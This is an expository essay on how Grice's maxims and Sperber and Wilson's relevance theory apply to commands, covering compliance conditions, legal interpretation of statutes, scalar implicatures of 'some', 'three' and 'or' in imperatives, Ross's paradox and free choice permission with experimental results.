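# Grice's Cooperative Principle and Relevance Theory Applied to Commands

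## What Grice and relevance theory claim, and what a command is

People regularly understand more than a speaker puts into words, and pragmatics is the branch of linguistics and philosophy that tries to explain how. Two theories have shaped much of this work. Paul Grice, a British philosopher, based his on the assumption that people who talk to each other are cooperating. Dan Sperber, a French cognitive scientist, and Deirdre Wilson, a British linguist, developed relevance theory by building on some of Grice's ideas and rejecting others. Grice took most of his examples from statements. The hearer of an order, request or instruction also has to act on it, so a wrong guess about what the speaker meant can lead to a wrong action. The same problem now arises with software that takes instructions in plain English.

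Suppose a woman phones her flatmate at five in the afternoon and says, "Buy some milk on your way home." He will assume that she means today's journey, that she wants a carton or two of their usual milk, and that he should bring it back with him. He will probably also conclude that they are nearly out of milk and that she thinks a shop on his route is open. Very little of this is in her words. If he bought a carton and left it on the train, he would have bought some milk on his way home, but she would still have reason to be annoyed.

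### Grice's cooperative principle

Grice presented his theory in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In the printed version, Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the observation that talk is normally a joint effort with some purpose, however loose, that everyone involved accepts. From this he drew the cooperative principle, on which speakers should make their contribution "such as is required, at the stage at which it occurs", by that purpose. Under it he placed four groups of more specific expectations, the maxims:

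- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, which means not saying what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Grice considered the list unfinished. He doubted whether the ban on giving too much information was needed, since relevance might already cover it, and he admitted that "be relevant" hid problems he found exceedingly difficult. He also thought the maxims were special cases of expectations that apply beyond talk. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. If I need sugar for a cake, I don't expect you to hand me salt, and I don't expect a good book while I am mixing the ingredients.

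Grice asked why we should expect speakers to cooperate. The dull answer, as he called it, was that people learn the habit in childhood and keep it. He wanted a better answer, and for a while he thought of conversation as a kind of tacit contract, but quarrels and letters didn't fit. He counted influencing others and being influenced by them among the central goals of conversation. He came to hope, without being certain it was possible, to show that anyone who cares about these central goals has reason to want conversation to be cooperative.

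A speaker can fall short of a maxim in several ways. He can break it quietly, and so mislead. He can opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"). He may be unable to satisfy one maxim without breaking another. Or he can flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the hearer has to work out what he means. Grice's example of flouting is a teacher's reference for a student who wants a philosophy job. The teacher praises the student's English and regular attendance, and writes nothing else. He plainly knows more, and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

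Grice used "say" narrowly, for something close to the conventional meaning of the speaker's words, together with the people and time he is referring to and the sense he intends for any ambiguous phrase. If the speaker conveys something beyond that, he implicates it, and what he conveys is called an implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, Alan asks whether Barb is going to Paul's party and she answers, "I have to work." She has said that she has to work and implicated that she isn't going. The difference affects how we judge her. If she has no work to do, she has lied, but if she does have to work and plans to go to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying.

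Grice called an implicature conventional when it comes from the meaning of a particular word. In "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave", the word "therefore" commits the speaker to the claim that the man's bravery follows from his being English. Grice was more interested in conversational implicatures, which hearers must be able to work out. On his definition, a speaker who says one thing conversationally implicates another if three conditions hold: hearers may presume that he is following the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle; to make his words consistent with that presumption, they must suppose that he thinks the second thing; and he expects them to be able to see that they must suppose this.

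One of Grice's cases shows the working in full. A and B are planning a holiday in France, and both know that A would like to visit his friend C if the detour isn't too long. A asks where C lives. B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." A can reason as follows:

1. B has said that C lives somewhere in the South of France.
2. To plan a route I need the name of the town, and B is aware of that. His answer gives less information than Quantity requires.
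3. Nothing suggests that he is opting out, so I go on presuming that he is cooperating.
4. If he had no adequate evidence about which town it is, naming one would break Quality. That would explain the vague answer, and nothing else I can think of does. So I have to suppose that he doesn't know the town.
5. He can expect me to see this, and he has done nothing to stop me thinking it.
6. So he has implicated that he doesn't know which town C lives in.

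The argument depends on the fourth line, where A reasons about what B has evidence for. Someone who gives an order isn't reporting anything, so the same derivation needs a different fourth line to work for a command.

Grice allowed that hearers may grasp an implicature at once, without going through such steps, but he counted it as conversational only if an argument of this kind could replace the intuition. He also thought that the argument could lead to more than one answer. For example, someone who is asked how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. That might imply that the friend is the type to steal, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepted that when the list of possible explanations is open, the implicature is indeterminate to the same degree.

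The implicatures of the prison remark and Barb's answer depend entirely on their setting, and Grice called such implicatures particularized. Barb's sentence would suggest something different if Alan had asked about her plans for the day. Other implicatures, which Grice called generalized, come with a form of words unless something in the situation prevents it. "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all of them do, though a speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding "indeed, all do". The "some" in the flatmate's instruction may also carry a generalized implicature.

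### Relevance theory

Sperber and Wilson kept Grice's idea that a speaker provides evidence of what she means and the hearer infers her meaning from it. *Relevance* (Sperber and Wilson, 1995) contrasts this with the much older view of language as a code, in which the speaker encodes a thought in sounds and the hearer decodes it. They argued that verbal communication does involve a code, but that what the hearer decodes is only part of his evidence. They disagreed with Grice about what guides the inference, and replaced the cooperative principle and all the maxims with a single notion, relevance.

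The notion is a technical one. As Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, define it, an input (a sight, a sentence, a memory) is relevant to someone when he can combine it with what he already knows and reach conclusions worth having. Other things being equal, more such conclusions mean more relevance, and more effort in perceiving, remembering and inferring means less. Their illustration is Mary, who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and rings her host to ask what is for dinner. He could truthfully tell her any of three things:

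- "We are serving meat."
- "We are serving chicken."
- "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46."

The chicken answer has more effect than the meat answer, because Mary can conclude everything from "chicken" that she can from "meat", and more. It takes less effort than the answer with the sum, which is logically equivalent but requires her to do arithmetic. Wilson and Sperber give no units for effect or effort, and their notion of relevance allows clear comparisons only in some cases.

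Two principles rest on this definition. The cognitive principle of relevance is a claim about minds in general: "Human cognition tends to be geared to the maximization of relevance." Wilson and Sperber think that evolution made attention, memory and inference work this way, so people have little choice in the matter. The communicative principle concerns ostensive stimuli, meaning anything a person does openly to get someone's attention and convey something: "Every ostensive stimulus conveys a presumption of its own optimal relevance." If I leave my empty glass where you will happen to see it, you may conclude that I might like another drink. If I wave it at you, I am asking for your attention and so leading you to expect that paying attention will be worth your while, and you can conclude that I *would* like a drink.

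"Optimal" has two parts. The hearer may presume that the utterance is relevant enough to be worth processing, and that it is the most relevant one compatible with the speaker's abilities and preferences. The second part explains many of the inferences that Grice explained with his maxim of Quantity. If someone wants you to know how her paper is going and says, "I've already written a third of the paper", you can infer that she has written only a third, because a larger fraction would have been more relevant and she would presumably have been able and willing to report it.

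Wilson and Sperber use the presumption of relevance to derive a procedure for understanding any utterance. The hearer follows a path of least effort, testing interpretations in the order they come to mind, and stops when his expectations of relevance are satisfied or he gives up on them. In their example, Peter asks whether John has paid back the money he owed Mary, and she answers, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." After hearing the "no", Peter expects an explanation. The assumption that comes to mind most easily is that people who forget to go to the bank may have no cash to repay their debts. This gives him the explanation he expects if "he" is John and "bank" means the financial kind, so he settles on that reading and concludes that John couldn't repay Mary because he forgot to go to the bank. He may never think of river banks. He adjusts the literal content and the implications together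 until they fit, rather than settling the literal content first.

Wilson and Sperber argue that a hearer is justified in stopping at the first satisfactory reading. A speaker who wants to be understood will try to word her utterance so that the first reading to satisfy the hearer is the one she intends. If she left two satisfactory readings open, he would have to do extra work to choose between them, and her utterance would no longer be optimally relevant. They concede that the reading he reaches may be wrong, but call it the best a rational hearer can do. Its reliability depends on how well the speaker has judged what will come to the hearer's mind first.

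This doesn't require the speaker to be cooperative in Grice's sense. Even a selfish, deceptive or incompetent speaker, they point out, intends her audience to think her words are worth attending to. They also use silence as an example. If you ask me a question and I pointedly say nothing, I may be conveying that I won't answer. On Grice's account, I can implicate that I am unable to give the information, because two maxims clash, but not that I am unwilling, because unwillingness violates the Cooperative Principle, which the hearer has to assume I am following to work out what I mean.

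### Imperatives, directives and compliance

The word "command" can mean a kind of sentence or a kind of act. Boisvert and Ludwig (2008), in *Semantics for Nondeclaratives*, distinguish these as mood and force. Mood is a grammatical property of a sentence. "Close the door" is in the imperative mood, which English marks by leaving out the subject and Japanese by an ending on the verb, as Kaufmann (2019) illustrates in *Imperatives*. Force is a property of what a speaker does in uttering a sentence. The philosopher John Searle calls an utterance a directive when the speaker uses it to try to get the hearer to do something. Orders and requests are both directives, but they differ in strength.

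People often issue directives without using imperatives. "My coffee cup is empty" can be a way of getting someone to fill it. "Could you close the door?" has the form of a question, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* notes that people usually respond by closing the door. Speakers also use imperatives without directing anybody. In Kaufmann's example, someone tells a stranger who wants to know how to get to Harlem, "Take the A-train." The speaker may not care whether the stranger gets there.

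An imperative also needs a different sort of meaning from a statement. On a standard view, someone understands "The window is closed" if they know its truth conditions, meaning what has to be the case for it to be true. This account doesn't work for "Close the window!", since nobody can sensibly reply, "That's not true." The usual solution is to give commands compliance conditions instead, which specify what must happen for the command to be carried out. A directive is thus meant to change the world to fit the words, whereas a statement is meant to fit the world as it is.

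Boisvert and Ludwig give the idea an exact form. Let *u* be the utterance of an imperative φ, A(*u*) the person addressed, and Core(φ) the corresponding statement about the future, so that the core of "Put on your hat" is "You will put on your hat". Then:

φ is obeyed relative to *u* if and only if A(*u*) brings it about that Core(φ) is true, intending thereby to fulfil *u*.

The intention matters to them because someone who takes out the rubbish by accident has not obeyed an order to take it out. This condition is stricter than many speakers need, since a person who wants the rubbish gone may not mind why it went. Fine (2018), in *Compliance and Command I*, instead explains the meaning of an imperative by the actions that comply with it and those that contravene it, while Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, speaks of realization conditions.

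Boisvert and Ludwig's approach extends naturally to conditional instructions. "If you are tired, go to bed" requires nothing of someone who isn't tired. Other combinations are harder, such as one Kaufmann discusses, "Jump out of the window, and land on the mattress." Anyone who complies with this command also complies with "Jump out of the window," but a speaker willing to give the full command may be unwilling to give the shorter one. Kaufmann also reports the complaint that compliance conditions alone don't explain why people use imperatives to direct each other.

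The hearer meets the compliance condition for "Buy some milk on your way home" if his flatmate's request leads him to buy any milk before he gets home, even if he leaves it on the train. Grice and the relevance theorists would explain the rest of what she conveyed differently. Grice kept what a speaker says close to the conventional meaning of her words, so he would treat the usual kind of milk as something she implicated. Sperber and Wilson let inference enrich the explicit content too (they call the result an explicature), so the usual kind of milk can be part of what she told him to buy. If he comes home with goat's milk instead, then on Grice's account he has done what she said but missed what she implied. On Sperber and Wilson's account, he may not have done what she told him to do.

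## Whether Grice's maxims apply to commands

Grice knew that his maxims fitted statements better than orders. In *Logic and Conversation*, he said he had written them as if the purpose of talk were "a maximally effective exchange of information", and that the scheme needed widening to cover influencing and directing what other people do. He did not widen it in that paper.

Grice came closest to widening the maxims in his car repair example, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four. Nobody in the example gives an order, and the expectation is about the helper's conduct. His other examples work the same way. A cook who needs a spoon doesn't expect a trick one made of rubber. Nor does she expect an oven cloth while she is mixing, though it may be useful later. A good helper also makes clear what he is doing and does it promptly.

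Grice's maxims can apply both to an order and to the response. Suppose a mechanic holds up a bracket with four holes and says to his helper, "Screws, please." He can be this brief because he can rely on the helper to work out from the job how many he needs.

### Leaving something out of an order

Quantity, Relation and Manner carry over to commands fairly easily. A speaker can order as much as the purpose requires and no more, order things that bear on it, and word the order clearly. Grice's argument about the friend in the South of France then has a counterpart. Two people are clearing the table after breakfast, and one says, "Put the butter and the cheese in the fridge." There are eggs on the table too. The other can reason as follows:

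1. She has told me to put the butter and the cheese in the fridge.
2. We are clearing the table. If she wanted the eggs in the fridge as well, our purpose would require her to mention them.
3. Nothing suggests that she is opting out, so I go on presuming that she is cooperating.
4. She can see the eggs, and mentioning them would have been easy. If she doesn't want me to put them in the fridge, that would explain why she left them out, and nothing else I can think of does.
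5. She can expect me to see this, and she has done nothing to stop me thinking it.
6. So she has implicated that she doesn't want me to put the eggs in the fridge.

The fourth line here is about what the speaker wants, whereas in the French case it was about what B had evidence for. The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because not wanting the eggs in the fridge is different from wanting them kept out of it, and she may not care. To reach a prohibition, the hearer needs a further premise, that she has a preference about the eggs one way or the other (perhaps she is about to make an omelette). Without that premise, someone who puts the eggs away has done more than she asked but hasn't gone against her wishes.

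### What takes the place of truth

Quality gives more trouble, because a command is neither true nor false. Poggi (2018), in *Conversational Implicatures and Legal Interpretation*, discusses this as an objection to reading statutes with Grice's maxims. She doesn't think it decisive, since theorists can reformulate the maxims for language that guides behaviour. One version she sets out is by the legal scholar Sinclair, who rewrote them in 1985 for lawmakers:

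- Quality: do not enact a provision that demonstrably fails to further the legislative purpose, or one for which you lack adequate evidence that it does.
- Quantity: make each provision cover all the persons and actions you intend it to cover, and no others.
- Relation: be relevant to the scope of the statute.
- Manner: use the words whose literal meaning comes closest to what you mean.

Sinclair replaces Grice's requirement of truth with usefulness. Another option is sincerity, which Braun uses for questions in *Implicating Questions*. Questions, like commands, aren't true, so he needed a substitute for truth, and he followed a suggestion by the linguist Stephen Levinson. Under Braun's Maxim of Sincerity, you should ask a question only if you want the hearer to tell you a true answer of some type. You shouldn't ask it if you believe that no such answer exists, or that the hearer neither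 believes nor has good evidence for any such answer. Braun wrote "want to be told" rather than "want to know" because teachers often ask questions whose answers they already know.

A similar maxim for commands might read:

- Command something only if you want the hearer to do it.
- Do not command it if you believe that the hearer can't do it.
- Do not command it if you have no standing to.

The first two conditions adapt Braun's. The third has no counterpart in his maxim, since almost anyone may ask a question. It helps to separate commands from requests and suggestions. A command relies on the speaker's authority. A request relies on the hearer's goodwill and usually serves the speaker, while a suggestion usually serves the hearer. If a neighbour with no authority over you orders you to move your car, you may well reply, "Who are you to tell me?", much as people reply "How do you know?"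 to a claim made without evidence.

The first condition is open to dispute. Searle held that every directive expresses the speaker's desire that the hearer comply, but Kissine (2016), in *Non-Assertion Speech Acts*, reviews the difficult cases. A father may give his son permission to watch a film while strongly wanting him to read a book instead, and people give advice without much caring whether anyone takes it. Some theorists reply that even a disinterested adviser must have a weak preference for being followed. Kissine instead defines a directive as a reason for the hearer to act, and he places permission and advice at the edge of the class. The desire condition looks safer for orders and requests, but even then a sergeant may pass on an order he privately regrets, in which case the relevant desire belongs to the officer he is speaking for.

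Hearers can reason from these conditions. The flatmate who gets the call about milk can presume that the caller thinks he can buy some on his way home, and so that she thinks a shop on his route is open. But she doesn't implicate that she wants milk. As Poggi notes, Grice denied that someone who says "It is raining" implicates that he believes it, because supposing he believes it is just supposing that he is following Quality. By the same reasoning, someone who says "Close the door" doesn't implicate that he wants the door closed. "Close the door, but I don't want you to" is about as odd as "It is raining, but I don't believe it."

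Speakers can also flout the conditions. In one of Braun's examples, a lecturer asks a student who missed the last lecture an elementary question about it. Both know the student can't answer, and the lecturer implicates that the student should have been there. A schoolteacher could do the same with an imperative by saying "Turn to page forty" to a pupil who has obviously forgotten his book.

### Whether speakers can implicate commands

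So far the commands have been explicit, and the implicatures have mostly been statements about what the speaker wants or believes. Braun asks whether a speaker can implicate something other than a statement. In his main example, David has worked with Earl for over ten years and has never seen him in a tie. One day Earl wears one, and David asks, "Are you wearing a tie?" Earl knows that David can see the tie, so David must want something other than a yes or no, most likely to find out why Earl is wearing it. Braun concludes that David has implicated a second question.

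Grice's theory does not cover this as it stands. In all his examples the speaker implicates a proposition, something true or false, and his definition requires the hearer to suppose that the speaker *thinks* it. Braun argues that this restriction is artificial, since Earl reasons just as Grice's hearers do. He therefore widens the definition so that the hearer may also need to suppose that the speaker wonders about something, or wants someone to tell him a true answer.

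Braun recommends a similar extension for commands but doesn't work it out. Presumably the definition would need another clause, under which the hearer has to suppose that the speaker wants him to do something. One of Braun's examples, taken from earlier work by Kent Bach and Michael Harnish, is "There is the door", said to someone who can already see it. Both people know that the remark is useless as information. The hearer can make it a sensible contribution by supposing that the speaker wants him to use the door, so she has indirectly told him to leave. Braun thinks that one command may also convey another. For example, "Buy some milk on your way home" may convey "Bring it back with you".

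A cautious Gricean could resist this by claiming that the caller implicates only the proposition that she wants the milk brought home, and that her flatmate works out for himself what to do about it. Both accounts predict that he will bring the milk home, but they differ over what he has done wrong if he leaves it on the train. On Braun's extended theory, he has failed to do something she indirectly told him to do, whereas on the cautious theory he has only disregarded a wish he knew about. Braun leaves open whether commands are a special kind of proposition. If they are, his extension adds a new way of implicating but no new kind of thing to implicate.

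### Orders between people whose interests conflict

The cooperative principle can apply to orders even though hearers would often rather not obey them, because Grice held that cooperation needs only a common *immediate* aim. Two people may mend a car together although each intends to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Similarly, a guard and a prisoner have opposed interests, but the guard wants the prisoner to understand his orders, and the prisoner usually wants to understand them too. Even a resentful employee who deliberately follows only the literal words of his boss's order relies on the maxims, because he has to work out what she implied in order to avoid doing it.

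Philosophers of law have argued in most detail about whether Grice's maxims apply to commands, because a statute seems to be a kind of order and courts have to decide what it implies. Andrei Marmor thinks the maxims can't govern talk inside a legislature. In *Can the Law Imply More Than It Says?*, he argues that such talk is highly strategic and that courts can't ignore this when they interpret the resulting laws. Laws are usually compromises. One lawmaker votes for a text meaning it to imply some further rule, another votes for it meaning it not to, and they deliberately leave the matter undecided. The problem doesn't arise when both agree on the implication, which is the first of four possibilities listed in a summary of Marmor's argument on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013).

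For example, two flatmates leave a third a note that says "Please clean the kitchen by Friday." One of them means this to include the oven and the other doesn't, but they keep quiet about it to avoid a row. Even if the third flatmate is willing, he can't discover what they jointly meant about the oven, because they never settled it. The conflict is between the people giving the instruction, so Marmor's argument doesn't apply to an order that one person gives to one unwilling hearer.

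Lawyers do, however, use rules of interpretation that look like Grice's maxims. One is *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that naming one thing excludes others. If a building's rules permit cats and dogs, a tenant may conclude that they don't permit parrots. The legal scholar Geoffrey Miller put this rule of interpretation under Quantity. Like the argument about the eggs, the tenant's conclusion depends on the assumption that whoever wrote the building's rules would have mentioned parrots if they had wanted to allow them. It also depends on the assumption that they thought about parrots.

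Poggi uses a 2004 Italian law to show how uncertain such arguments can be. The law lets judges appoint an administrator for people who can't manage their own assets, and has no clause requiring a defence lawyer to take part. Some judges took the law to be complete and concluded that no lawyer was necessary. Others read it together with the civil procedure code, which generally requires one, and thought the legislature had seen no need to repeat the requirement. In Grice's terms, the first group presumed that the lawmakers had said enough, and the second that they had avoided saying too much.

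A similar dispute arose in the United States over the Mann Act, which made it a crime to transport women across state lines for "prostitution or debauchery, or for any other immoral purpose". In *Caminetti v. United States* the Supreme Court applied it to consensual extramarital sex, although Congressman Mann's committee had reported that the law was aimed only at commercial vice. Sinclair defended the decision with his version of Quantity: lawmakers who wanted to leave such cases out wouldn't have used so broad a phrase. But another traditional rule, *ejusdem generis*, narrows a general phrase at the end of a list to things of the same kind as the items before it. Slocum, in *Conversational Implicatures and Legal Texts*, explains that rule as a scalar implicature, so a Gricean can argue for either reading.

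Slocum rejects the claim that legislation is too uncooperative to carry implicatures. As Poggi reports his view, the cooperative principle asks people to cooperate only in using language, which they can do without sharing any other goal. The philosopher Claudia Bianchi offers another reply, based on Sperber's work. A wary hearer needn't presume that the speaker is benevolent or competent, only that she wants to seem so. He then looks for the reading she might have expected him to find relevant enough. Poggi thinks this works well for witnesses under cross-examination but not for statutes, because legislators are supposed to direct people rather than manipulate them.

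Poggi accepts Slocum's distinction and argues that even linguistic cooperation is missing from legal interpretation. In conversation, she says, people follow the maxims because they expect each other to, and they usually know which maxim takes priority when two conflict. Judges share rules of interpretation but have no settled order for applying them, so nobody can be sure in advance that a court will read a law according to the maxims. Macagno, Walton and Sartor, in *Pragmatic Maxims and Presumptions in Legal Interpretation*, treat both the maxims and the legal rules as presumptions and would rank them by the purpose of the law. Poggi answers that interpreters also reconstruct the purpose in different ways, so it can't settle which presumption comes first.

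Poggi's evidence comes mostly from court cases, and cases reach court partly because people disagree about them. A dog owner who sees a "No dogs" sign and goes to another park has relied on a shared expectation, but no law report records it. Poggi replies that the number of disputed cases doesn't matter if the outcome is never certain beforehand. That standard seems too strict, since friends misunderstand each other too. Surveys of how lay people read rules test the expectation more directly.

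Statutes may not be the best test of commands. Allott and Shaer (2017) point out that some utterances guide behaviour but clearly aren't directives. Most of the trouble in law arises because a text has several authors and readers apply it years later to cases nobody foresaw. Neither is true when someone asks for the butter to go in the fridge, but both can be true of a staff handbook that several managers drafted and that new employees still follow after those managers have left.

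## What "some", "three" and "or" imply inside a command

Someone who asks for the butter and the cheese to go in the fridge may not care what happens to the eggs. It can be just as unclear whether a speaker who says "some" when she could have said "all" cares about the rest. For statements, linguists explain what "some" suggests by ordering words on a scale from strong to weak, such as "all, most, many, some" (Verbuk, 2011). "All" is stronger than "some" because a statement with "all" entails the same statement with "some": if Anna ate all the biscuits, she ate some of them. When a speaker picks the weaker word, hearers have reason to infer that she couldn't vouch for the stronger statement. This inference is called a scalar implicature.

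A command's strength depends on its compliance conditions. One command is stronger than another if every outcome that complies with the first also complies with the second, but not the reverse. Suppose there are ten boxes in a hall. To comply with "Move all of the boxes", the hearer has to move all ten. Grice held that "some" is compatible with "all", as Huang and Snedeker (2009) explain, so on his view the hearer can comply with "Move some of the boxes" by moving any number from one to ten. "Make tea" is neither stronger nor weaker than "Make coffee", since a person can comply with either and not the other.

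### Moving some of ten boxes

A hearer who has to act on "Move some of the boxes" can reason as follows:

1. She has told me to move some of the boxes.
2. "Move all of the boxes" would have been stronger and no harder to say. If she wanted all ten moved, our purpose would have required her to say so.
3. So she isn't asking me to move all ten.
4. She has a preference, one way or the other, about whether any boxes stay.
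5. So she wants me to leave at least one.

The fourth line is the same extra premise that the argument about the eggs needed, and neither her words nor her cooperativeness supports it. This matters if he moves all ten boxes. He has failed to comply if the fifth line is right, but if he was entitled to infer only the third, he has complied and done some unnecessary lifting.

Statements also allow two conclusions, one stronger than the other. In *Quantity Implicatures*, Geurts quotes John Stuart Mill's 1865 discussion of a speaker who says, "I saw some of your children to-day." Mill thought the hearer could infer that the speaker didn't see them all, but only by presupposing that the speaker must have known whether he had. Without that presupposition, the hearer can conclude only that the speaker wasn't in a position to say "all".

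The assumption about preference behind a command seems shakier than the assumption about knowledge behind a statement. A person who has seen some children has usually noticed whether any were missing, but a person who wants boxes moved may well not mind whether a few stay behind. So we should expect "not all" to be a less safe conclusion from a command than from a statement.

Some commands do seem to imply "not all". Katsos (2017) cites "Make some faces happy", an example from Miller, Schmitt, Chang and Munn, as conveying "some but not all". The faces serve no further purpose that could explain the wording, so the hearer will look for a reason the speaker said "some". With the boxes, the purpose often decides whether "some" implies "not all". If she is clearing a path to the door, she needs only some of them out of the way, and he can move the rest if he likes. If she is filling a van that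 holds six, he should leave four.

### Prohibitions and permissions

A prohibition reverses the scale. Suppose a computer holds ten log files and someone says, "Don't delete all the logs." The hearer complies by deleting any number from zero to nine. "Don't delete any of the logs" would be stronger, because it would require him to delete none. Since the speaker didn't say "any", he can conclude that she isn't forbidding him to delete some. If she also cares whether some are deleted, she wants some deleted, so leaving all ten would be a mistake. Acting on this reading is riskier than it was with the boxes. He can carry a box back but may not be able to restore a log, and her words don't specify which logs to keep.

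Permissions need a different ranking, since nobody disobeys "You may take some" by taking none. A permission is stronger if it allows more, so "You may take all of the biscuits" is stronger than "You may take some of the biscuits". A hearer who is told the weaker sentence infers that the speaker hasn't given him permission to take them all. This amounts to a ban only if he needed permission, as he does if the biscuits are hers. He then can't justify taking them all by saying that she might not have minded.

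The word "may" has an implication because it is weaker than "must". *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) gives the example "You may take the train", from which hearers infer that they may also not take it.

### Bringing three chairs

"Bring three chairs" can mean at least three or exactly three. If it means at least three, someone who brings four has complied, and "Bring four chairs" is a stronger command. By the same reasoning as with the boxes, the speaker isn't asking for a fourth chair, and if she has a preference about it, she doesn't want one. If "three" means exactly three, no outcome complies with both "Bring three chairs" and "Bring four chairs", so neither is stronger. The hearer needs no implicature to know that he shouldn't bring a fourth, because the literal meaning of the command excludes it.

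Linguists disagree about whether the basic meaning of "three" is "at least three" or "exactly three", and everyday commands support both readings. If you are asked to bring three chairs because three guests have nowhere to sit, a fourth does no harm, but adding a fourth egg to a cake that needs three may spoil it. In a permission, "three" can set an upper limit, so someone who may take three biscuits can take two.

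English speakers can mark the difference with "just", though "just" is itself ambiguous. Thomas (2021), in *Taking stock of theories of the imperative*, contrasts two uses of "just take one". When strawberries are running out, it means "take one and no more". When a guest is politely refusing them, it means "all I'm asking is that you take one", and the guest is welcome to a second. He explains the difference by treating "just" as part of what the speaker commands in the first case and as applying to the command itself in the second, where she makes no stronger request than that the guest take one.

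Thomas adopts an analysis on which a speaker who uses an imperative commits herself to acting as though she wants its content to come about. On the "no more" reading, she is committed to preferring that the listener not take a second strawberry. On the "all I'm asking" reading, she is merely not committed to preferring that the listener take one. The boxes example led to the same two conclusions without the word "just". Thomas argues that wishes are involved as well as demands. A boss can tell an employee "You just have to work until five today" and then ask him to stay until six, but "Just work until five today" followed by the same request sounds contradictory. A speaker can rule out the weaker reading with "only", since "Only take one strawberry" always sets a limit.

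### Posting or burning a letter

"Or" is weaker than "and", so it too should have a scalar implicature. Chierchia (2017), in *Scalar Implicatures and Their Interface with Grammar*, imagines a host, Mary, speaking to her guest John about bringing wine or dessert. She plausibly means that he isn't required or expected to bring both, and nothing in the example suggests that she would be annoyed if he did.

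"Or" raises a deeper problem, which Alf Ross pointed out in 1941. Anyone who complies with "Post the letter" also complies with "Post the letter or burn it", so the second command is weaker and should follow from the first, just as someone told to move all the boxes can conclude that he is to move some. Yet the inference from "Post the letter" to "Post the letter or burn it" seems absurd. According to Aloni's *On choice-offering imperatives*, if it were valid, a person told to post a letter would be justified in burning it.

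One reply is that the inference is valid and only seems wrong. The Grice Club (2011), a blog about Grice's work, credits the philosopher R. M. Hare with defending it this way, by appeal to Grice. Such a defence can start from the fact that the original order still stands whatever else follows from it, so a person who burns the letter has disobeyed it. The weaker command seems wrong because anybody who *uttered* it would suggest that burning was acceptable, and the person who said "Post the letter" suggested no such thing.

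Grice's maxims can explain how "or" comes to suggest that the hearer may choose. If a speaker says "Post the letter or burn it", the hearer can reason that "Post the letter" would have been shorter and stronger, so she isn't insisting on posting. She must then accept some outcome in which he complies without posting the letter, and the only way to do that is to burn it, so she accepts burning. The same argument, starting from "Burn it", shows that she accepts posting. He used the same kind of reasoning to conclude that he needn't move all the boxes.

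The argument works only if the speaker has decided what she will accept. "Use the blue key or the green one, I forget which" doesn't leave the hearer free to choose, because only one of them opens the door. Aloni accordingly distinguishes commands that offer a choice from those in which "or" merely presents alternatives. *Free choice and other reasons for disjunctions* argues that "or" commands grant a choice only when the hearer's own preferences are what separates the options.

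Other theorists make the choice part of the command's meaning. Aloni and Ciardelli, in *A logical account of free choice imperatives*, treat an imperative as a partial specification of a set of options. "Post the letter" and "Post the letter or burn it" then specify different options, and on their definition of entailment the second doesn't follow from the first. Barker, in *Imperatives Denote Actions*, also uses Ross's puzzle to test his theory, in which imperatives stand for actions and not for anything true or false. A drawback of such accounts is that compliance alone no longer determines which of two commands is stronger.

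### Permission to have cake or fruit

The philosopher Hans Kamp drew attention to a related problem in the 1970s. From "You may have cake or fruit", people conclude that they may have cake and that they may have fruit. In standard logic, something is permitted if at least one acceptable outcome includes it. An acceptable outcome with fruit in it would be enough to make "You may have cake or fruit" true, even if cake were forbidden. With ◇ for "it is permitted that", the logic gives

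◇(A ∨ B) = ◇A ∨ ◇B,

so at least one of the two is permitted, whereas hearers conclude ◇A ∧ ◇B, that each of them is. Linguists call this inference free choice.

Adding a free choice rule to the logic makes matters worse. In standard logic, "You may have cake" entails "You may have cake or set fire to the kitchen". With the new rule, permission to have cake would therefore imply permission to set fire to the kitchen. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) concludes that logicians must either restrict the rule or give it up. Its restricted version allows the inference that an option is permitted only if that option isn't otherwise forbidden.

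The argument that worked for the letter fails for "You may have cake or fruit". "You may have cake" is logically stronger, so a hearer might reason that the host didn't say it because he may not have cake. By the same reasoning he may not have fruit, and then the host has permitted nothing. Geurts avoids this by having the hearer ask what the host might have in mind, rather than why she didn't use a stronger sentence. If she were allowing only cake, she would have said so, and likewise for fruit, which leaves the possibility that she allows either. Geurts regards free choice inferences as ordinary quantity implicatures.

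Negation seems at first to favour the view that free choice is an implicature. "You may not have cake or fruit" forbids both, as standard logic predicts, and implicatures generally don't arise under "not". A theorist who makes free choice part of the meaning has to explain why the negated sentence doesn't just mean "you don't have a free choice", which would be true if only cake were forbidden. Tieu, Bill and Romoli (2024), in *An experimental investigation of implicature and homogeneity approaches to free choice*, describe Simon Goldstein's answer. On his account, "You may have cake or fruit" means that both are permitted and presupposes that either both are or neither is. The negated sentence keeps this presupposition but denies that both are permitted, so it follows that neither is. *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice* also takes a semantic approach, proposing a single solution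 to Ross's puzzle and Kamp's.

### Experiments on free choice

If free choice is an ordinary quantity implicature, people should draw it about as readily as others of that kind. Marty, Romoli and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Free Choice*, tested this with pictures of food, marked to show what a diet allowed, required or forbade. Participants judged whether a sentence was a good description of the picture. In each critical case the sentence was true on its standard logical meaning and only the inference was false, so a rejection suggested that the participant had drawn the inference. The results for the 50 people in the third experiment were:

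| Sentence | What the picture showed | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| It is permitted that you eat either the pear or the burger | Only one was permitted | 95% |
| It is permitted that you eat the banana | The banana was required | 33% |
| It is not required that you eat the burger | The burger was forbidden | 47% |
| It is not required that you eat both the pear and the burger | One of them was required | 48% |

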